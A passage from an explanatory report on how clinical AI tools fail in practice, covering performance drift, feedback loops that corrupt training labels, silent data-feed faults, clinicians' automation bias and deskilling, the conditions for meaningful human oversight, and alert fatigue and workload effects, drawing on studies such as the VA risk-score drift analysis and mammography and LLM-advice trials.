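A model can also become outdated while it stays in the same health system. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate which of its more than five million primary care patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the same version of the score to records from 2016 to 2020 and followed outcomes into 2021. Among patients in the top 10% of scores, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The rise in the false positive rate led to 18,288 more false positives in the final year. Nearly all the change came after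 2018, much of it during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Anyone monitoring overall accuracy would have seen nothing, because it was 89.9% in both the first and last years. The AUC also stayed stable.

The model seems to have ranked patients about as well as before. In both years, the top 10% contained about 48% of the patients who later had one of the outcomes. But the share of all patients with an outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so a list of 10% of patients was now too long. Multiplying 48% by 3.0% and dividing by 10% gives 14.4%, almost exactly the observed predictive value.

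Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had changed most, such as clinic visits and laboratory results, but this did not reduce the drift. They add that recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without changing the order of the patients, may not help either, because the score is a percentile. The health service could shorten the list, but it would then miss more people. Some ill patients may have stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic, so it is also unclear how many of the extra "false positives" were healthier than before.

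The drift also changed the group of patients described by a quality-of-care measure, although a manager reading the quality report would have seen a steady service. Several of the service's offices track the proportion of high-risk patients who see a palliative care team, which treats symptoms and supports people with serious illness. That proportion was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020. But among the high-risk patients who had such a visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61.2% to 69.1%.

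A model's predicted risks can become inaccurate over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but mortality had fallen to 2.8%. An average hospital would then have appeared to have nearly two-thirds fewer deaths than predicted. A surgeon might also have refused to operate on a patient whose real risk was acceptable.

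Updating a model can correct much of this. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* used the records of 141,696 patients to predict kidney injury that begins in hospital. Models trained on data from 2010 and 2011 performed significantly worse on patients from 2012 to 2017, and refitting them with newer records improved performance in nearly every case. But a model refitted only on a small set of new records may fit patterns peculiar to that set and lose useful ones learned from the old data. The researchers therefore combined a model trained on old data with one trained on new data, which performed best. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a separate 2025 study of kidney injury that also found drift, though the drift varied, and found that updating helped.

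### When predictions change the data

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, new records no longer show how patients fare independently of the model, though updating the model assumes that they do.

The self-fulfilling predictions described earlier are the clearest case. In the main example from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, because a model predicts that they will live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

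Suppose the centre has 100 patients of each kind and used to treat them all. The model learned from those records that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. These numbers are invented:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
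| Deaths | 80 | 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, yet the AUC improves because the two groups now differ more. A calibration check would show that the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived. If the centre responds by retraining the model on the new records, however, the model will predict 30%. It will then be well calibrated, and these patients will look even less worth treating.

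The paper's numerical experiments found AUC increases of more than 0.1 in harmful cases, without assuming extreme treatment effects. AUC can also fall when a tool helps patients. If doctors give high-risk patients an effective treatment, fewer of them have the predicted outcome. The model's AUC may then fall, and a hospital might withdraw a tool that was saving lives. The proofs cover a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital had previously treated everyone or no one. They show that a change in AUC alone can't reveal whether a tool helps, but they don't show how often hospitals are misled this way.

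Feedback can also corrupt the labels, meaning the record of which patients had the disease. Suppose a sepsis tool raises a false alarm for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason. The doctor takes a culture and starts antibiotics to be safe. The patient may then meet the computed definition of Sepsis-3, in which case the false alarm is recorded as a correct prediction, and retraining makes similar alarms more likely. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a feedback loop with intensive care data and found that the false positive rate grew with the number of updates. They also examined how the result depended on clinicians' trust in the model, and proposed discarding records whose labels were likely to be wrong.

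Another simulation, by Vaid and colleagues, used data from 130,000 critical care admissions. According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% specificity after a single retraining, with sensitivity fixed at 90%. A model built after a hospital had started using a separate kidney injury model lost 8% to 15%. A hospital that checks each tool separately could therefore miss the effect of one on another. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients the predictions have affected.

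The sizes of these effects depend on how the researchers assumed clinicians would respond. Evidence from working hospitals is harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts from Epic's second version may have prompted cultures and antibiotics, which would have inflated its measured accuracy. They find it reassuring that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions, but this reassurance is limited because alerts from the first version could already have influenced the earlier rate. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem for the version they tested by hiding its scores from clinicians. Their AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3 lies within Wong and colleagues' range, so inflated labels probably don't explain most of the second version's good results.

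### Inputs that change without an error message

Before a hospital can use a model, someone has to match each of the model's inputs to a field in the local records, and the hospital has to decide how the model should handle missing values. At Mass General Brigham, the team replaced missing values for oxygen delivery with "room air", meaning no extra oxygen. This is usually sensible, because staff may record oxygen only when they give it. But if the connection that supplies these values failed, a patient on high-flow oxygen would appear to be breathing normally without help. The sepsis score might then fall without the software reporting an error.

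A changed code can have a similar effect. If the laboratory replaces a blood test and gives the new one a different code, a model that still uses the old code receives no result, as if no doctor had ordered the test. Many models accept missing values, and some use them to predict risk, because doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well. The patients' risk scores could then drop on the day of the change.

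A change of units is easy to detect only when it produces absurd numbers. A creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 1 milligram per decilitre is about 88 micromoles per litre, and a simple range check would reject 88 milligrams per decilitre. But if an 80-kilogram patient's weight is entered in pounds, as 176, the number is still a believable weight in kilograms. A tool that calculates doses by weight would recommend 2.2 times the correct dose. Anyone who checked the dose against the same record would see the same wrong weight.

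The timing of data can also differ between research and live use. A research database may file a blood result under the time when the nurse took the sample, although the result reached the ward two hours later. A model tested on that database is, in effect, given results before they were available. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that both the matching of inputs and the timing of data can change when a model moves from research into live use.

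Software updates can also change what a score means. The sites in Wong and colleagues' study needed thresholds between 14 and 37 to catch the same share of cases, which shows how much the scale can vary. If a hospital installs a new version of a model or retrains the old one but keeps its threshold, the model may raise far more or far fewer alarms without anyone having chosen that change.

There is some evidence that such changes matter. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites work by Luijken and colleagues, who found that changes in how clinicians measured the inputs made predictions inaccurate in nine real-world examples. It is much less clear how often a code, unit or data feed changes unnoticed in hospitals. Most studies of performance over time use registries or research datasets, where researchers have usually cleaned the data and there is no live connection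 to break.

### How much local testing and updating can fix

Developers can reply that these faults are no cause for alarm, because a hospital can validate a model on its own patients, monitor it and update it when performance slips. Good evidence supports this for new settings and for drift. A silent test like the one at Mass General Brigham can show which wards a tool suits before it affects any patient. During the first years of COVID-19, researchers in New York built survival models that monitored their own calibration and updated themselves when it became too poor. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* reports that the models stayed well calibrated through successive waves and always outperformed their original versions.

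Epic's second version did better than the first, but how much local tuning contributed is unknown. All four health systems had tuned the model locally, but Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier problems with its methods. Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy of the second version for comparison.

Gains from retraining can also be modest. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* describes an attempt to improve predictions for veterans involved with the legal system. Retraining raised the positive predictive value by 0.7 percentage points, which would bring an estimated five more of these patients a month into a prevention programme. The retrained model correctly predicted more suicide attempts, but no more deaths.

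Even extensive local testing can miss a wrong target. If a hospital had checked the care-management algorithm against its own patients' costs, the algorithm would probably have passed, and retraining it on those costs would have reproduced the bias. Finding the bias requires comparing the scores with a different measure, such as the number of chronic illnesses, separately for each group of patients.

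Periodic checks can also be too slow to catch a broken data feed. The calibration of the COVID-19 models was checked after every 500 new patients. A hospital that admits 20 relevant patients a day would need 25 days to reach that number, plus time for the outcomes to be known. An automatic update might also fit the model to the faulty data, making its predictions wrong again once someone repaired the feed. Counting missing values and plotting the average of each input every day would reveal many such faults within hours or days, although an occasional weight entered in pounds could still go undetected.

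Feedback is the hardest problem for this approach, because the records used to check the model already reflect its influence. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, who devised the radiotherapy example, recommend a cluster randomised trial in which only some clinicians have access to the model. The hospital then compares the two groups' patient outcomes instead of measuring how well the model predicts. Comparing outcomes before and after a launch is easier, but other changes in care during the same period can distort the result.

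Hospitals also have little guidance on when a change in performance should lead them to act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring after launch, but offered few agreed thresholds for action or standard responses, and little evidence from monitoring systems in routine use. A hospital that sees a model's predictive value fall from 18% to 14% therefore has to decide for itself whether to retrain the model, shorten the list or switch the tool off.

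## How clinicians stop or pass on AI errors

The last safeguard against a wrong model output is often the doctor, nurse or pharmacist who reads it. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on this "human in the loop", according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Several research teams have tried to measure how many wrong outputs clinicians catch.

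### Why a review is not an independent check

If clinicians reviewed cases independently of the software, they would notice the cancers it missed as often as they would without it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested this in *Automation bias in action* (2026) with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI, then six weeks later examined the same cases with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 cases in which it marked something harmless.

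On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Suppose such a tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers. If the readers judged independently of the tool, they would miss about three of those ten (29%). At the rate measured with AI, they would miss about six (61%).

Readers also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) on the missed cancers with AI, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without it. This drop is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it.

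Even in the cases where the tool wrongly marked something, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they did not simply obey it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without AI. With the tool, which marked three areas with scores of 35 or less, only two readers did. A low score seems to have reassured them much as a missing mark did. The study was small, and everyone read without AI first, so the reading order may account for part of the difference.

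An earlier eye-tracking study, described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), found that AI improved cancer detection and helped radiologists pay more attention to suspicious areas. Directing radiologists' attention helps when the tool marks the right place, but it can do harm when the tool marks nothing.

Doctors and an AI model can also be wrong on the same cases when the doctors haven't seen its advice, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared two groups of doctors with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases, of which the model got four wrong. Most doctors in both the senior and less senior groups, working without the model's help, also got those four wrong, although most of the senior group was right on 23 of the 40. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate,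 but they are the cases in which a hospital would most want its doctors to disagree with the model.

AI support can still improve screening overall if the tool finds enough extra cancers to outweigh those that readers miss because it did not flag them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76).

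### Two errors and how to count them

A clinician can make a mistake by following incorrect AI advice or by ignoring correct advice. To count either type of mistake, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without the advice.

One way is to ask twice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, family doctors looked at ten skin lesions and recorded a diagnosis, a plan and their confidence. They then saw an AI diagnosis, which was sometimes wrong, and chose whether to change their answers. Suppose a doctor goes through 100 cases in this way and the results are these:

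| | Advice right (80 cases) | Advice wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 56, all stay right | 14, of which 7 switch to the wrong answer |
| Doctor wrong at first | 24, of which 12 switch to the right answer | 6, all stay wrong |

This doctor follows wrong advice in 7 of the 14 cases where it could do harm and ignores right advice in 12 of the 24 where it could help, so both rates are 50%. Accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but seven patients who would have been diagnosed correctly without the tool are now misdiagnosed.

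The other common design gives advice to only some clinicians, or on only some cases, and compares accuracy with and without it. This is closer to ordinary use, where the advice may be on the screen before the clinician has formed a view, but it can't show which individual decisions the advice changed. Asking clinicians for an answer both before and after they see the advice can show that, but may understate the advice's influence because they have already committed to an answer.

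Hospitals often have only the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject. Two doctors might each receive 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and reject 10. If one rejects exactly the wrong ones and finds the right answer each time, all 100 patients get the right decision. If the other rejects 10 right ones and accepts the 10 wrong ones, only 80 do. Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a possible warning sign, but only alongside clinical audit, since a rate near zero may reflect either blind acceptance or a very good model.

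### Biased advice and 457 clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment discussed here. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician was to see two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

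| | Change from the 73.0% baseline, without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about two points of the lost accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Explanations may therefore give some protection, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

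Biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as standard advice raised it. At that ratio, a tool without explanations would lower average accuracy if more than about one case in five received biased advice. The average can mislead, however, because a model biased against one group of patients would lower accuracy for that group every time while raising it for everyone else.

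The cases were written descriptions, and half of the advice came from a biased model, so we can't tell from the study how much accuracy would fall in a working hospital. But the clinicians often failed to recognise bad advice even when they had the X-ray and test results.

### Language models and trained doctors

Advice from a language model comes in fluent sentences, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how such models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations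 for three of the six cases.

Doctors offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 8 to 20. For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if those cases account for the whole gap, reasoning scores on them were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation may have been larger.

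GPT-4o's age matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A more important limitation is that every group received advice, so the trial shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not whether the doctors would have done better with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below a no-advice baseline.

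Clinicians may respond differently to AI in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a doctor's notes were written with a chatbot's help. The classifier did hardly better than chance, which the researchers take as compelling evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's content. But the result would also fit if the doctors had paid the chatbot little attention. In Kenyan clinics, by contrast, 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations from a language model appeared in the final notes, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin.

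### How far experience protects

Experience helps, though less than one might hope. In an experiment from 2023 that Sánchez appraises, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested category of suspicion, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

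| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so reviewing only those cases would make a department's juniors look as safe as its seniors. The groups differed when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced readers were then right less than half the time. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study were also experienced.

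The AI in all these studies made far more errors than a tool in clinical use should, with errors in 30% of the test cases in Dratsch's experiment and half of the AI-assisted cases in the two vignette trials. It is unclear which way this distorts the results. Frequent errors could put readers on their guard, so they might miss rare errors more often. The readings also affected no patients, and people may take more care when they do.

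Some of what is called automation bias may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, so a hospital that replaced the tool with a confident colleague would still have some of the same problem.

### When good advice goes unused

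In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases. All the doctors could use the usual reference material, and half could also use GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who had the model may have gained so little from it because they wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

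Results were more favourable in the study of rare orthopaedic diseases. The less senior doctors were mostly right on 16 of 40 cases without the model's help and on 27 with it, while the seniors improved from 23 to 33. Even with help, the less senior group remained mostly wrong on nine cases that the model had diagnosed correctly, and the seniors on four. The study could show little about whether the model's errors mislead doctors who would otherwise be right, because before receiving help neither group was mostly right on any case that the model got wrong.

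Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and reports that it is strongest among highly trained experts. This tendency can coexist with the automation bias seen in experiments, although the two seem to conflict. In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong advice. The same resistance could make them less accurate when the advice is right and their own first view is wrong.

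*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People working with AI did better than people alone in 85% of studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

For language models in medicine the pooled evidence is much thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible studies that compared clinicians working with a model and clinicians working without one. The main results were:

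| Outcome | Studies pooled | Estimate with the model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as high | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined diagnosis and management score | 2 | 4.88 points higher | 0.65 to 9.12 points higher |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.18 shorter to 4.97 longer |

The first row is of almost no use to a hospital because its interval stretches from a twelvefold fall in accuracy to a 33-fold rise. A rise that large would be possible only if clinicians alone were right about 3% of the time. The second row is less certain than it looks because its confidence interval concerns only the average effect. The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study might fall, runs from about 32 points worse to 41 points better. Wang and colleagues also found that the quality of documentation improved,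 but about 26% to 36% of it, depending on the study, still had factual errors. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. It can't support a claim that adding a clinician makes a language model safe or that the model improves the clinician's performance.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on an AI tool may get worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI routinely. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The confidence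 interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The comparison was not randomised, and Sánchez lists what else could have changed between the two periods: the mix of patients, the season or a trend already under way. The mix of patients is a particular worry because once a centre uses AI routinely, the procedures still done without it may be unusual in some way. Adjusting for measured differences did not remove the association. Three months of data are also too few to show whether the loss lasts. The endoscopists may have lost some skill, or they may have become less watchful because they were used to a prompt. Reduced watchfulness would probably be easier to reverse. Medical Economics describes deskilling among endoscopists as "already documented", which is too strong for one study of this kind.

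Supporters of the technology can also argue that the fall in unaided detection matters little if the AI is nearly always on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised adenoma detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If AI adds that much when it is on, and detection drops by 6 points when it is off, overall detection is higher than before AI was introduced once AI assists in more than about 30% to 40% of procedures. This calculation combines results from different countries, and the extra adenomas in one of the trials were mostly small. Patients examined when the system is down may still be worse off, because the hospital then depends on the skill that may have declined.

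Sánchez suggests that units regularly check how well staff perform without AI, but says the right size for such a check is unknown. By a standard calculation, a unit would need roughly 820 unaided procedures before and another 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. An endoscopist who did 40 a quarter would need about five years for each half of the comparison. Such audits could work for a large centre or a group of hospitals, but would rarely detect a decline in an individual doctor's performance in time.

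### What meaningful oversight needs

Human judgement protects patients only if the reviewer has knowledge of the AI system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene, according to Duke Health's *Comment*. It summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, a collaboration between Duke University and the Dutch hospital Erasmus MC.

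Any one of these can be missing while the others are present. A nurse who sees sepsis alerts one patient at a time can't tell that most of the hospital's alerts are false. A doctor may know a note-writing tool's weaknesses but have 30 drafts to sign before going home. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which used newborn discharge as its test case, found that staff who noticed or reported a concern did not necessarily have any control over the final decision. A pharmacist with full authority can't stop a dose that the system has already released.

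A signature doesn't prove any of the four, a point that *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* makes about required sign-offs. Its literature review found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, goes further and calls human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance". Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a right one. Sánchez also notes that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

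For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) surveyed 19 data scientists and interviewed 61 intensive care doctors and nurses. They argue that clinicians should carry full accountability only for systems that they can interpret, predict and control. If an AI system doesn't meet those conditions and is less reliable than people, responsibility should move away from the user, or the AI should not assist with the task. If it doesn't meet them but is at least as reliable as people, hospitals should consider letting it work alone. Both the data scientists and the clinicians already preferred full automation for monitoring patients' data. This is expert opinion about what would be safe rather than a test of it, but it implies that clinician review should count as a safeguard only when clinicians have the means to review the AI's work.

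The four conditions are sensible, and I know of no plausible way to oversee a system without them.

But meeting them may not be enough. The breast screening readers had long experience and could mark any area they liked, but still missed most of the cancers the tool had missed.

### Remedies

Explanations are the most common proposal for helping clinicians catch AI errors, but the results so far are weak. Besides the 457-clinician study, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation added, but the gain from the explanation was not statistically significant. One reason may be that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the model reached it. A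 persuasive explanation can also raise trust in wrong outputs as well as right ones. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says there is "still a lot to be done to develop better explanation tools".

The format of the explanation may matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that format had a large effect among doctors answering radiology questions. However, neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a clear gain over no advice, with improvements of 5.0 and 2.5 points respectively. An explanation is most likely to help if the clinician can check it against something other than the model, such as the marked area on a scan or a named guideline.

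Another remedy is to withhold advice when the tool is likely to be wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2023 study in which this reduced automation bias. Suppose doctors see 100 cases and adopt whatever advice they are shown. In the 80 typical cases, the tool is right 95% of the time and doctors alone are right 85% of the time. In the 20 unusual cases, the tool is right 50% of the time and doctors alone 70%. Doctors would get 82 cases right without the tool, 86 with advice on every case, and 90 with advice only on the typical cases.

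The gain depends on identifying the unusual cases beforehand by some means other than the model's confidence. A tool that withholds advice should also show that it has not assessed the case, because the breast screening readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there.

Clinicians could instead record their own judgement before they see the advice. This keeps the first reading independent and gives the hospital the data to count both kinds of error. The rare-disease study suggests that doctors who have already answered will still accept a good deal of correct advice. But clinicians can anchor on their first answer, and the extra step takes time.

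Recording a judgement protects patients only if the hospital acts on it. A screening service might, for example, require a second reader to check any area the first reader marked before the AI's result appeared. On Taib and colleagues' figures, that would keep the 71% sensitivity for cancers the tool misses. It would also bring back many needless marks, because the readers' specificity on the tool's false alarms was only 21% when they worked alone. None of the trials described here directly compared reading before the AI's result appears with reading after it, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

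Training has the least certain effect. Flawed advice still misled the doctors in Pakistan after 20 hours of training, but every participant was trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors receive such training. That work concerns the use of good advice, and training that makes doctors readier to use a model could also make them readier to follow its mistakes. To test this, researchers would have to give trained and untrained doctors the same mixture of right and wrong advice and count separately how often each group rejects right advice and follows wrong advice.

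## How workload and organisation turn faults into harm

Staffing, the order of work and the terms on which a hospital bought a tool largely determine whether clinicians check its output. A nurse may be able to recognise a false alarm in seconds but never get to it, and a doctor who would spot a wrong line in a letter may not read the letter.

### When the more sensitive setting protects fewer people

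In a hypothetical hospital, 50 patients a day deteriorate, and an AI tool can run at either of two alert thresholds. Answering an alert takes six minutes. Staff have a combined 15 hours a day for this work, enough to answer 150 alerts.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 100 | 300 |
| Ill patients flagged | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Staff time needed | 10 hours | 30 hours |
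| Alerts answered | 100 | 150 |
| Ill patients reached, if staff answer at random | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Threshold B reaches ten fewer patients a day than threshold A and uses five more hours of staff time, even though it looks better in any test of the model. The share of ill patients reached is the share flagged multiplied by the share of alerts answered. B therefore reaches more ill patients than A only if staff answer more than three-quarters of its alerts, which would take 22.5 hours of staff time a day, or 15 hours if each alert took four minutes.

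The result also depends on the order in which staff answer alerts. Alerts arrive throughout the day, and a nurse who answers a moderate score at nine o'clock can't know that a much higher one will come at noon. If staff could answer the highest scores first, B would be slightly better than A, because their first 100 alerts would be the same ones that A produces and the other 50 would lead them to a few more ill patients.

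### Alert fatigue

The example assumes that the last alert of the day gets as much attention as the first. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested that assumption using the records of 112 American primary care clinicians. The clinicians' software generated reminders from simple rules, not AI. Acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same consultation, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A heavy workload alone had no clear effect.

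That last finding is useful to a hospital because removing repeated reminders is cheaper than hiring nurses. But the study was observational, and a clinician who rejects a reminder may be right to do so.

Alert load can also jump when nobody has changed the threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) compared the three weeks before each hospital system's first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, but sepsis alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The extra alerts came when staff had the least time to deal with them.

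Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, organised the work differently when it introduced a model that predicts patient deterioration. Specially trained nurses in a remote centre reviewed the alerts, which ward staff didn't see, and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital when a patient needed attention. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, followed the programme as it spread to 19 hospitals. Patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days where the programme was running than where it had not yet started (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%). This is good evidence for the model and the nurses together, although the comparison can't separate their effects and hospitals joined in stages rather than at random.

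### Work that moves to someone else

A tool can save time for one group of staff by shifting work to another. Campbell and colleagues (2014) measured this for telephone triage in a randomised trial of 20,990 patients at 42 English general practices. In one arm, nurses with decision-support software phoned patients who had asked to see a doctor that day. Much of the work moved from doctors to nurses, but patients had 48% more contacts with the practice over the next 28 days than under usual care, and the total cost was about the same. The software wasn't AI, but a practice that buys an AI triage tool should also count all patient contacts and the total cost, because counting only doctors' appointments would show a saving that the practice as a whole didn't make.

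Google built a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness, and it performed very well on stored photographs. Beede and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020). Nurses had previously photographed patients' eyes and waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read the images, whereas the model could give a result within minutes.

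The AI system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images in the first six months as too low in quality to grade. Good photographs need a dark room, and most of the clinics didn't have one to spare. The clinics also had to upload images over the internet, and at one clinic a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

Rejecting poor images is a sensible safeguard when the model is considered alone, but under the study protocol it led to travel for patients and extra work for eye specialists. Nurses had to refer every patient with an ungradable image to a specialist, often at a distant hospital. Some nurses thought this a needless hardship and discouraged patients from taking part, which gave some people a reason to go unscreened.

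Google's team later changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed ungradable images before anyone had to travel. In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published a study of 7,651 patients at Thai primary care sites, which partly overlapped with the fieldwork. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists reading the same images, and its specificity was almost identical to theirs. The programme still referred nearly a third of patients, for disease, poor vision or unusable images. The study measured screening accuracy, not how many people kept their sight, which depends on whether the hospitals could see and treat them. Google has since licensed the model to companies in Thailand and India.

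### How an error in a note reaches a patient

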